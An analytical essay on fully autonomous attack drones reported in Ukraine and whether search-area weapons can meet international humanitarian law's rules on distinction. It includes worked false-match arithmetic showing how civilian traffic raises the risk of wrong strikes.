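In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* about a trial that he said took place two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, and searched for targets with onboard AI. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) describes them as quadcopters programmed to fly to the front line and switch to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were meant to detect and attack any target in a set area.

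Nobody watched the strikes, because there was no connection to the drones and no video, according to Kokhanovskyy, who is quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and Kokhanovskyy's side inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. On a contested front, shellfire or a piloted drone could also have killed them, and the only named witness runs a company that makes drones. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says that Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems.

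If the account is true, the test is an extreme example of a search-area weapon. The drones' target profile accepted any target, so the users could protect civilians, medics, soldiers trying to surrender and their own troops only by choosing where and when to use the drones. InternetUA points out that such a mission needs careful planning and risks friendly fire and attacks on civilians. It is also unclear whether the drones found and hit targets as well as human pilots would have. Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the trial.

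Small Wars Journal suggests that the Chasiv Yar case would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal weapons against people in combat, but the UN Panel had made a similar report about Libya five years earlier. Both claims are weak because the munition's mode in Libya and the cause of death at Chasiv Yar are uncertain.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone killed three people in an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *The New York Times* published an investigation in August. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. The physical evidence is better than for the earlier cases, though much of it comes from Ukraine.

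The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer inside each, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Ukrainian investigators said that the drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. They also reported finding unencrypted data, including terrain images that could keep a drone on its programmed course and code that they said showed which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

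The investigators inferred from this that the attack has two stages. First, a person programs the drone to fly to a site, such as a petrol station. As the drone approaches, its software picks an object there, such as a propane tank, and steers the drone into it.

It is easier to establish that a drone was unsupervised than that it chose its own target. Investigators can check a wreck for an antenna, and without one nobody could have steered the drone or aborted its attack by radio. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would not need an antenna either, but neither Meduza nor the Norwegian report discussed below mentions a cable. A camera and a computer could have guided the drone to a fixed point by matching the ground to stored images, so the claim that software chose the final target depends on the code. The public has only the Ukrainian account of what the code does.

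Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report on the investigation, includes two outside comments that fit this more cautious reading. Nvidia told the newspaper that its modules have many uses. Kateryna Bondar, an AI researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the modules the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, which is a narrower claim than saying this drone chose its target.

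Even if the investigators are right, the person who programmed the drone decided more than the user of a Harpy does, by choosing a particular petrol station. A human chose the target if "target" means the site, but not on the ICRC's stricter reading, because that person did not know which object would trigger the strike.

The software may not have caused these deaths by choosing the wrong target. Tu.no reports that the drone crashed into a wall while trying to reach the station and that its remains killed the three people. The more serious decision came earlier, when someone sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. A petrol station is not a military objective by nature, so a person had to judge whether its use or purpose made it one. A classifier trained to find propane tanks cannot make that judgment. With a live link, an operator might at least have seen people nearby and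 turned the drone away.

Ukraine is running such trials too. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently, though Meduza notes that no one has reported deaths from them. These tests are compatible with Kyiv's promise not to "field" such weapons only if a combat test does not count as fielding. In October, Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA, pe fondul intensificării dezbaterii privind armele* reported that both sides use drones that find, follow and destroy targets. Ukrainian soldiers told the broadcaster that people still make the decision to attack.

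### How jamming favours onboard selection

A piloted drone normally needs two radio connections, one to carry video to the pilot and one to carry commands back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies until the receivers can no longer pick out the signal. Jamming tends to work best near the target, where the drone is far from its pilot and close to the defenders' jammer. Hills and buildings also block more of the signal as the drone descends. The pilot may therefore lose the video in the last seconds, when steering matters most.

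One remedy for jamming is to let the pilot choose an object while the link still works. Machine vision then locks on and steers the drone for the rest of the dive. According to Meduza, armed forces had used machine vision at scale only in this way before the recent experiments. Such a drone is a homing munition, because a person has picked the target, and the ICRC likewise does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it locks on automatically. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. That is hard to reconcile with Tu.no's report that both sides have used AI to hit targets chosen by an operator, unless the prohibition covers only the choice of target.

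Lock-on fails if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has seen a target. The user can then send the drone to fixed coordinates, which can hit a building but not a vehicle that has moved. Jammers also interfere with satellite navigation, which would explain why the drones at Zaporizhzhia carried stored images of the terrain. To hit something that moves, the drone must find it with its own sensors, so the person's last decision is to choose an area rather than an object. Defenders also can't use radio detectors to locate a drone that doesn't transmit.

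Flying drones without a constant live link has become fairly common in Ukraine, according to Small Wars Journal, but this does not by itself mean that a machine chooses the target. Jamming does not force an army to automate that choice, because drones can also be controlled through a fibre-optic cable that jammers cannot block. Both sides use such drones, although the cable reduces their range and manoeuvrability. Russia sent its drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves, and an army that needs a trained pilot for every drone can launch fewer at once, which gives it another motive to automate target selection. A rule that kept target selection in human hands would therefore have military disadvantages, but a jammed army would still have options.

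Cutting the link also leaves investigators with less evidence after a strike, because there may be no video or operator's log. A government can then deny a violation more easily. The drones at Zaporizhzhia were a partial exception because some failed to explode and their computers were not encrypted. Russia could remove that source of evidence by encrypting the computers in the next batch.

### Away from ordinary practice

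These cases differ from what the ICRC describes as ordinary practice. Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against targets that are military objectives by nature and in places without civilians, sometimes putting up barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Typical examples are automatic guns that protect ships from missiles and systems that protect vehicles from projectiles. The ICRC describes mines as an exception because armed forces have used them with far less restraint.

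| Practice or case | What the weapon was meant to hit | Civilians nearby | Who could intervene after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practice, according to the ICRC | Missiles, military radars, warships | Usually absent or kept out | An operator, in almost all cases |
| Libya, 2020 | Militias | Not established | Nobody according to the UN Panel, the operator according to STM |
| Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Any target in the area | Not established | Nobody, according to Kokhanovskyy |
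| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Probably propane tanks at a petrol station | Present | Probably nobody |

In an account published in October 2025, before the reports about Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia, the ICRC warned that armed forces were investing in swarms and widening both the types of target and the situations in which they use autonomous weapons. It gave loitering munitions as an example of autonomous weapons built for offence. Its sources for these trends include the Libya report and the work of Bode and Watts, so its warning does not independently confirm either.

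Practice is moving away from all three restraints, though the evidence is uneven. It is strongest for the loss of real-time supervision, because of the drones without antennas. Weapons are also clearly being designed for a wider range of targets, since the early Harpy hunted radars and most of the munitions in the catalogue can attack people. Evidence that armed forces now let weapons choose targets among civilians is thinner and comes mainly from one strike. Most of the AI known to be in use on either side in Ukraine still steers a drone toward a target that a person has picked.

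Cost will probably not slow this trend. A ship's defensive gun is expensive and has a trained crew beside it, while the computer in the Russian drones costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it from resellers, as Ruberry notes.

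## Can an attack be lawful if no one has picked the individual target?

No general rule of IHL expressly requires a person to pick each target before a weapon strikes it. Any such requirement must follow from broader rules, above all distinction. Governments agree that these rules apply to autonomous weapons but disagree about how. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes missions for governments to analyse and deliberately omits legal conclusions.

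### The rules in Additional Protocol I

Under the basic rule in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.

Article 52(2) sets two tests for a military objective, and an object that fails either one is civilian. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross may pass both tests today but fail them next week, when the front has moved.

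Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at "a specific military objective", or if it uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. France voted against Article 51 when states negotiated the Protocol, but the ICRC's *Rule 12* treats this definition as customary law, which would also bind states outside the treaty.

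Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, but not for tanks.

Governments disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares their military manuals. Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief and rules out mere speculation. Sari thinks no fixed threshold can be right, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

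These rules assume that a person is there to have the doubt. Once a search-area weapon is active, its software only compares sensor readings with a profile. People therefore have to deal with doubt beforehand by deciding what goes into the profile and, if the profile is learned, the minimum score for a strike. If Sari is right, a manufacturer cannot set one minimum score for every mission, because a score that is acceptable over an evacuated front line may be far too low over a road full of buses.

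### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

A weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and unlawful wherever it is used, if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. An indiscriminate attack can also involve a lawful weapon, such as a rifle fired blindly into a crowd. If the anti-tank munition is lawful over the evacuated front line of Case B but not among the civilian traffic of Case C, the problem in Case C is the attack rather than the weapon itself.

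Critics have often objected to autonomous weapons themselves rather than to how people use them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (Schmitt, 2013), a reply to these critics, quotes Human Rights Watch's claim that fully autonomous weapons would "be unable to meet legal standards". Wood (2025) answers in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon includes ship defences that navies have operated for decades, so a claim that all autonomous weapons are indiscriminate would have to apply to those too.

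That answer refutes a blanket claim but doesn't settle how to judge a particular model of weapon. The ICRC asks whether people can use the weapon lawfully in all the circumstances in which its use is normal or expected. This is stricter than asking whether any lawful use exists, since almost any weapon could be used lawfully in an empty desert. An anti-ship munition designed for the open sea could pass the ICRC's test even though using it in a crowded harbour would be unlawful. If a munition's maker intends it for autonomous use in towns, people would have to be able to use it lawfully there for it to pass.

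The ICRC thinks that some swarms, and weapons that keep learning after launch, may be indiscriminate by nature, because engineers can predict their behaviour only as a range of probabilities. But probability alone cannot be the problem, since artillery shells also scatter and a gunner knows only roughly where each one will land. The gunner's estimate is useful because it comes from many test firings under comparable conditions. A swarm or a learned profile is harder to defend when no one has tested it in surroundings like those of the mission.

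Experts who work with governments disagreed about whether these weapons are unlawful by nature, according to Afina's *Regional Perspectives on the Application of IHL to LAWS*. UNIDIR consulted them in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore between November 2024 and March 2025.

### What is a "specific military objective"?

Even if a search-area weapon is lawful in itself, Article 51(4) still requires its user to direct each attack at a specific military objective. The case that this is impossible can take the form of four premises and a conclusion:

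1. An attack is indiscriminate unless the attacker directs it at a specific military objective.
2. A specific military objective is an individual object, not a class of objects.
3. Only a person can direct an attack, and a person can direct it only at an object that he or she has identified.
4. The user of a search-area weapon has not identified an individual object at activation and makes no decision afterwards.
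5. Therefore every attack with a search-area weapon is indiscriminate.

The first premise comes from the treaty, and the fourth is true by definition if nobody supervises the search. The dispute is about the second and third premises.

Sari makes the best case for the second premise. The treaty refers to "a specific" objective, and its rules on doubt concern a particular person or object. An attacker must also verify "the objectives to be attacked", which are the things the weapon will hit. Even if mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, that does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

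National manuals support this reading. Denmark's manual requires attackers to seek information about the specific nature of the individual or object, and the American manual requires them to confirm that it is the intended target. Courts have also asked about particular targets. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried General Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. An assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeal judges refused to infer from the character of the zones that attacks there were lawful.

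These judgments rule out treating everything in a zone as a target, but someone can use a search-area weapon without doing so. Unlike a shell, which hits whatever is where it lands, a Harpy passes over houses and people and dives on a radar.

The alternative reading accepts a target that the user has described but not located. In the ICRC's strict version, users must ensure when they activate the weapon that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for any change they can reasonably foresee. On this view, the user need not know which warship will trigger the strike, but must have good grounds to believe that only lawful targets will.

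The relevant class is everything that can trigger the weapon, which may be larger than the class the user hopes to hit. This partly answers Sari's example of the lorry. Knowing only that rocket launchers are military is not enough to answer it, but a commander can do so if they established before launch that there was good reason to believe no lorry in the area fits the profile.

*Target profiles* (2020), by the NGO Article 36, contrasts weapons that apply force to a "what" with those whose commander has specified "where and when". An artillery officer who fires at coordinates knows the place but may be wrong about what is still there, while the user of a search-area weapon knows the target's description but not its exact location. The law has long allowed attackers to aim at a place despite some uncertainty about the object. It would be odd if aiming by a description that is accurate enough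 in the search area could never count as directing an attack.

Military practice supports the same conclusion. Sensor-fused and similar munitions already choose individual targets within a group (CNAS 2021). American policy goes further and permits weapons that select targets themselves. According to CNAS (2023), the current directive requires these weapons to finish their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or ask an operator. The US government evidently does not believe that someone must always know which individual object will be attacked.

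This evidence is limited because a person using sensor-fused munitions at least knows which group is being attacked, and because a government's policy may be wrong about the law. But under the strict argument, it would also be unlawful to use a ship's automatic gun to shoot down missiles nobody has individually chosen. Few governments would accept that, and many delegations at the UN talks want to regulate some autonomous weapons instead of banning them all, which makes sense only if some attacks with them can be lawful.

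Sari does not accept the strict conclusion either. He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed. He argues that nobody can complete the duty to verify at launch, because the individual object is still unknown, but that an operator and a machine can share the tasks, with the machine doing some after activation.

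The ICRC rejects that division for legal judgements, which it reserves for people. Because no person acts after activation, it concludes that people must make those judgements in advance, and it relaxes the requirement that they know the individual object. Sari keeps that requirement but does not insist that a person do all the work. Neither position leads to a ban on all search-area weapons.

The reading based on everything that can trigger a strike is better, mainly because the alternative would outlaw accepted defences along with dangerous weapons. Attackers would still face other limits. The ICRC's *Indiscriminate attacks* explains that Article 51 also bans any bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. A single strike by one munition may not be a bombardment in this sense, but the ban suggests that attackers have less freedom to group targets where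 civilians are concentrated.

### When the user expects some mistakes

No profile is perfect, so it matters how much error this reading tolerates. The ICRC and Wood give different answers.

Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon in an area with civilian construction vehicles, some of which it may mistake for tanks. He thinks the attack could still be lawful. Destroying the tanks might be vital, the weapon might be the most discriminating one available, and the risk to civilians might not outweigh the military advantage. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to launch a weapon against military vehicles when civilian vehicles in the area can reasonably be expected to trigger it.

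The disagreement comes from how each side classifies the destroyed digger. Wood applies the proportionality rule to it, as the law does to a house damaged by a bomb that hits the tank next door. But that rule covers civilian harm from an attack on a military objective, and a munition that destroys only a digger has struck no military objective. Wood's approach works only if the whole search counts as a single attack on the tanks, whereas the ICRC treats each selection and strike as a separate attack.

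An honest mistake is not automatically a violation. A tank gunner who reasonably mistakes a digger for a tank has still tried to hit a military objective. The user of a search-area weapon is in a different position if he or she knows beforehand that diggers match the profile and are working in the area, because the mistake is then a foreseeable result of the plan. In that case, the ICRC's answer is more convincing. Where a wrong match is possible but very unlikely, Wood is right that the possibility alone does not make the attack unlawful. Cases between these two are difficult and depend on how often the profile wrongly matches the traffic in that area.

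### Why tanks are easier than trucks

A target profile describes an object's physical features, while Article 52(2) defines a military objective by what it contributes to military action and what its destruction would achieve. The profile and the legal definition match best for objects that are military objectives by nature.

The first reason is that their status is relatively stable. A warship usually contributes to the enemy's military action both when the weapon is launched and three hours later. A farmhouse can lose its status as soon as the soldiers leave, and a hill may matter only while someone fights over it. An object that is military by purpose is even harder to assess, because its status depends on what the enemy intends to do with it. The ICRC argues that the signs of such intentions are too varied and context-dependent for a general profile.

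Military objects also tend to look or sound different from civilian ones. In the ICRC's example, a merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine, but a profile for the utility trucks that soldiers use may also fit trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Better sensors can reduce this confusion between similar objects. They do little to detect when an object stops being a military target, because a farmhouse looks much the same the day after the troops leave.

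Even so, an object that is military by nature is not always a lawful target. A tank displayed outside a museum has the right shape but contributes nothing to the fighting. Destroying a working tank must also offer a definite advantage at the time of the strike, which it may no longer do after a ceasefire. The ICRC therefore claims only that objects that are military by nature are lower-risk targets. It wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to these targets, and in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) it objects that negotiators removed this restriction from their draft.

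### Three difficult targets

A radar that tracks both airliners and military aircraft can be a military objective if it guides the enemy's air defences. Article 52(2) does not exempt an object just because civilians also depend on it. The danger to airliners then counts as expected civilian harm in the proportionality assessment. The ICRC includes indirect harm in that assessment if the attacker can reasonably foresee it.

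A search-area weapon has trouble classifying such a radar because the transmission does not show who receives the data. Suppose a civil airport's radar feeds an air defence unit in the morning and the link is cut at noon. The radar transmits on the same frequency all day, but it is a military objective only until noon, and under Article 52(3) it is presumed not to be in military use if there is doubt. A planner who wants to attack it should choose it as an individual target on current intelligence. For a wide search, the planner should leave its frequency out of the target profile or keep the airport outside the search area. A radar built for the military is easier to classify, although the planner would still have to consider whether destroying it would leave aircraft without guidance.

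A civilian truck that the army has requisitioned to carry soldiers is a military objective by use. As the ICRC points out, it is one only while that use lasts, and destroying it at another time is unlikely to bring any military advantage. A weapon that searches for this type of truck may therefore hit another truck of the same model, or hit the right truck an hour after the army returned it to its owner. Reading the number plate would prevent only the first mistake. For this sort of target, the individual-object reading gives the right practical result even for lawyers who reject it as a general rule, because someone has to know how the truck is being used shortly before the strike.

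The third target is a tank with a broken track, and its crew is climbing out to surrender. The tank may remain a military objective, since its gun may still work and the enemy could recover and repair it. But the crew is protected by Article 41, which forbids attacks on anyone who is, or should be recognised as, *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through capture, surrender or incapacity. This protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

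A strike on the tank would probably kill the people beside it. Afina reports that experts found the law ambiguous where a weapon targets an object but the attack will kill enemy personnel. The attacker could claim to be targeting only the tank, but that is a poor defence if a person watching would have seen the crew surrendering and could have waited.

With a search-area weapon, nobody may be watching when a crew surrenders. Wood relies on the Rendulic rule, which comes from a trial of German generals after the Second World War. Under it, soldiers are judged on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. A commander who launched two hours earlier could not have known that this crew would surrender. But the commander could have known that friendly infantry would reach the area by then, and tank crews mostly surrender when there is someone nearby to surrender to. A search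 far behind enemy lines is much less likely to hit a surrendering crew than one just ahead of an infantry advance. The by-nature rule makes it easier to classify the tank as a military objective, but it does not protect the people around it.

### Profiles that describe people

The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It argues on legal grounds that a person's protection depends on their status, conduct and intent, which can change within seconds, but the user has to judge them before knowing who will trigger the weapon.

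Surrender is hard to recognise, partly because the law does not prescribe a single gesture for it. Belgium and France, among others, treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier who bends to lay down a rifle may also look to a sensor like one who is about to shoulder it. Wounded people are hard to recognise too, since they may lie still, thrash about in pain or stumble towards the enemy to get medical help.

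Wood replies that critics demand more than the law requires. Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so a weapon only has to recognise outward acts such as raising the hands or laying down arms. Wood says that machines can already do this reliably. At sea and in the air, the recognised signals include lowering a ship's flag and waggling an aircraft's wings.

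Wood argues that an attacker's legal duty to spare the wounded depends on what information the attacker has. An infantryman in a trench who hears a wounded enemy scream must hold fire. A pilot or gunner far away often cannot tell that someone is wounded, but this does not make air strikes or artillery unlawful. An injured soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target.

This is a good reply to the claim that every weapon must recognise every wounded soldier, but it is less persuasive for a weapon that seeks out individual people. A drone that hovers close enough to detect a person's outline may have a better view than the pilot, and it makes little sense to excuse it because its designers gave it no way to detect that the person is unconscious. Wood writes that attackers must either be able to recognise incapacity or accept limits that allow attacks only when the enemy is clearly not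 incapacitated, and a profile based only on body heat meets neither condition.

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on their reasons. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them for the enemy does not, though both may move in the same way. Carrying a gun is not a reliable sign of participation either. Afina notes that herders in some regions carry weapons to guard their livestock.

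People have made this kind of mistake without autonomous weapons. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes "signature strikes", in which drone operators attacked groups of men whose identities they did not know because the men showed characteristics associated with terrorism. A person who relies on the same crude description as the machine may also judge badly.

Wood is more optimistic about wars between regular armies, where soldiers wear uniforms that software can recognise, than about conflicts in which fighters blend in with civilians. Uniforms help to tell soldiers from civilians, but medics, chaplains and wounded soldiers wear them too.

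The ICRC also invokes Article 40, which prohibits denial of quarter, meaning fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. An armed force might violate it by releasing many anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury, since it could expect them to strike people already out of the fight. A swarm of such weapons might keep finding survivors one by one, unlike an artillery barrage, which cannot accept a surrender either but does not pick out survivors afterwards. The ICRC says only that such use may breach the rule, depending on the circumstances. That caution is justified because the rule concerns how a force conducts hostilities, and a single mistaken strike would not prove a policy of leaving no survivors.

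These arguments do not show that existing law already bans every anti-personnel autonomous weapon. A short search of a sealed military position containing only active fighters could conceivably comply. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat situations without a significant risk of violations, and it describes its proposed prohibitions as additions to existing law. Laurent Gisel, who heads its unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, defends the proposed ban in the *Proceedings 24th Bruges Colloquium* because he thinks the risk to civilians outweighs the weapons' military usefulness. According to Afina, some participants at UNIDIR's consultations thought the distinction between targeting people and targeting objects affected the legal answer, while others did not consider it decisive.

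### Distinction in the four cases

The table below shows the results of applying the two readings of "specific military objective" to a munition that searches without an operator. The middle column assumes that a person must identify the object, as the strict argument requires.

| Case | If a person must know the individual object | If everything likely to trigger a strike must be a lawful target |
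|---|---|---|
| A: warship radars at sea | Unlawful | Lawful if the profile excludes merchant radars |
| B: tanks on an evacuated front | Unlawful | Lawful if ambulances and returning civilians are unlikely to match |
| C: tanks among civilian traffic | Unlawful | Unlawful if the traffic can be expected to cause false matches |
| D: people in a town | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Case A is the easiest to defend, provided that the planner has checked the frequency bands. The munition could still attack a warship that has lowered its flag to surrender, because a radar receiver cannot detect a flag. A surrender is unlikely during a search far from any other forces, but the risk would matter if the munition flew into a battle already under way.

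Case B can also satisfy distinction, though evacuation removes only the civilians. Armies also bring armoured ambulances to the front, which are protected even when they are built on the same chassis as a troop carrier. The planner needs a profile that fits the carriers but not the ambulances, or reliable knowledge that no ambulances will be in the area.

In Case C the tanks are as lawful a target as before, but far more objects can trigger the weapon by mistake. The attack is indiscriminate if the commander has reason to expect that a bus or lorry will match the target profile, or launches without finding out what else could trigger the weapon. A profile that reliably rejected all the local traffic could in principle keep the attack from being indiscriminate, but the manufacturer's assurance that the weapon recognises tanks would not be enough, since the commander needs to know how it reacts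 to everything else on those roads.

Case D fails even on the more permissive reading. Everyone in the town gives off body heat, and the outline of a rifle does not show whether the person carrying it is a soldier, a guard or someone about to surrender. The commander cannot say at activation that everyone who may trigger the munition will be a lawful target, and has good reason to believe that some will not be.

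## How do area, time and civilian traffic affect the chance of a wrong strike?

Whether a commander has reason to expect a false match is partly a matter of arithmetic, and a legal adviser can do most of it on paper before launch. The adviser starts with the ground that the munition's sensor will cover:

*area swept = speed × sensor width × flight time*

Sensor width here means the width of the strip that the seeker examines as the munition flies along. The next step is to estimate how many civilian objects are in that area and how often the profile mistakes one for a target:

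*expected false matches = area swept × civilian objects per square kilometre × false-match rate*

The false-match rate is the share of civilian objects that fit the profile when the munition passes them. "Expected" means the average over many similar missions, so a result of 0.5 means one false match for every two missions. The adviser can estimate true matches in the same way, using the number of targets per square kilometre and the detection rate (the share of real targets that the munition recognises).

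The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed this kind of search theory for naval warfare during the Second World War. *Modelling Maritime SAR Effective Sweep Widths for Helicopters in VDM* (2023), a study of rescue helicopters, explains his measure of sensor width. A sensor usually finds objects close to its path and misses more of those further to the side. If p(x) is the chance of detecting an object at sideways distance x, the effective sweep width is the area under that curve:

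*W = ∫ p(x) dx*

A sensor that finds everything within 250 metres on either side has an effective width of 0.5 kilometres, and so does one that finds half of everything within 500 metres on either side. The effective width depends on the sensor, the kind of object and the conditions, so a width measured for tanks on a clear day may be wrong for tanks in fog. The example below uses the plain width of the strip and counts missed targets separately, because Koopman's effective width already allows for misses and combining it with a detection rate would count them twice.

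### Case C with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. The 100-square-kilometre box of Case C holds 8 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, spread evenly. The munition flies at 100 kilometres per hour and scans a strip 0.5 kilometres wide, so in an hour it covers 50 square kilometres and passes an average of 4 tanks and 100 civilian vehicles. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-match rate of 1%, it would average 3.6 true matches and 1 false one, so about 22% of its matches would be wrong.

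A munition that destroys itself in its first strike acts on only one match, not 4.6, and there is a 22% chance that this match, and therefore the strike, is wrong. The chance is this high even when the profile correctly ignores 99 of every 100 civilian vehicles, because civilian vehicles outnumber tanks by 25 to 1.

| Situation in the box | Expected true matches | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
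|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tanks, 200 civilian vehicles, one hour | 3.6 | 1 | 22% |
| The same, half an hour | 1.8 | 0.5 | 22% |
| 8 tanks, 2 civilian vehicles, one hour | 3.6 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| No tanks, 200 civilian vehicles, one hour | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The row with two civilian vehicles resembles Case B, the evacuated front line. The same munition with the same profile is about 80 times less likely to choose a civilian vehicle there.

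The calculation counts every recognised tank as a true match, including one whose crew is surrendering beside it. Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* separates legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and argues that attackers must take precautions against false positives at every stage. A false-match rate from an engineering trial covers only the classification stage.

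### Why a shorter flight does not improve the odds

The swept area appears in both counts, so it cancels out when the adviser compares them:

*false matches per true match = civilian objects per target × (false-match rate ÷ detection rate)*

In Case C this is 25 × (0.01 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.28. Speed, sensor width and flight time are not in the formula. A shorter flight, for example, reduces the number of wrong and right matches in the same proportion.

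Shortening the flight of a munition that can strike only once reduces the chance of a wrong strike, but less than proportionally. If matches occur independently and at random, a one-hour flight has about a 22% chance of ending in a strike on a civilian vehicle. Halving the flight lowers this only to 20%, because the munition will probably have struck something within the first half hour. A six-minute flight lowers it to 8%, mostly because the munition usually finds nothing to strike, so the chance of hitting a tank also drops, from 77% to 29%. A cap on flight time would therefore limit how many civilians an armed force hits, but it wouldn't make each strike more likely to be right.

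Flight time matters much more if the tanks have left, because no true match can end the search and the munition goes on examining civilian traffic. After an hour and 100 civilian vehicles, the chance that at least one has matched is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance is about 40% after half an hour and 87% after two hours, when the munition has swept an area equal to the whole box. The intelligence about the tanks also gets older during the flight. An adviser should therefore ask how likely it is that any targets are still there, as well as how many there were at the last report.

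The base rate is the share of real targets among everything the sensor examines. When the base rate is low, a system can have high overall accuracy and still perform poorly. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), only 2,629 of the 438,189 aerial images in the New Zealand test set contain a vehicle, so a program that always answered "no vehicle" would be right 99.4% of the time. The researchers also tested BLIP2, a general-purpose model that describes images in words. When it reported a car in the New Zealand images, a car was there only about 14% of the time. A manufacturer's claim of 99% accuracy is of little use to an adviser who doesn't know what mix of objects the manufacturer used in its tests.

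The American Patriot air defence system had the same problem in war. Aircraft and missiles come to it, so it does not search an area, but it also has to pick a few targets out of heavy traffic. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee. In two other incidents, Patriots misclassified coalition aircraft as missiles and fired at them, killing three aircrew.

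Two wrong firings in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but they made up 18% of those eleven engagements. The board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so that "even very-low-probability failures" could kill friendly crews. It also blamed identification signals that worked very poorly, weak links between units, and a largely automatic procedure whose operators had learned to trust the software. The US Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode because of past friendly fire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026).

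The ratio of civilian objects to targets also helps to explain why autonomous weapons have worked acceptably at sea. As the ICRC describes, forces usually keep these weapons away from civilians. This keeps the ratio low, so even a mediocre target profile can produce few wrong strikes. If a force sends the same weapon into ordinary traffic, the ratio rises and wrong strikes become more likely, however well the weapon performed before.

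### Errors that come in groups

The model unrealistically assumes that vehicles are spread evenly and that each has the same small chance of matching. Civilian vehicles use roads, so a munition that follows a main road will pass far more of them than the average for the box. Traffic also changes during the day. If a market doubles it to 400 vehicles, the wrong share in Case C rises from 22% to 36%.

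Errors also tend to repeat. Suppose the 1% false-match rate comes from a trial in which one vehicle in every 100 was a type of lorry that the software always mistakes for a target, and no other vehicle caused a false match. If a quarry in the search box uses that type of lorry, and it makes up 20 of the 200 vehicles in the box, the expected number of false matches rises from 1 to 10. About 74% of the munition's matches would then be wrong. Sending more munitions with the same software would not average out the error, since each would make the same mistake. A second pass over the same lorry would not provide an independent check either.

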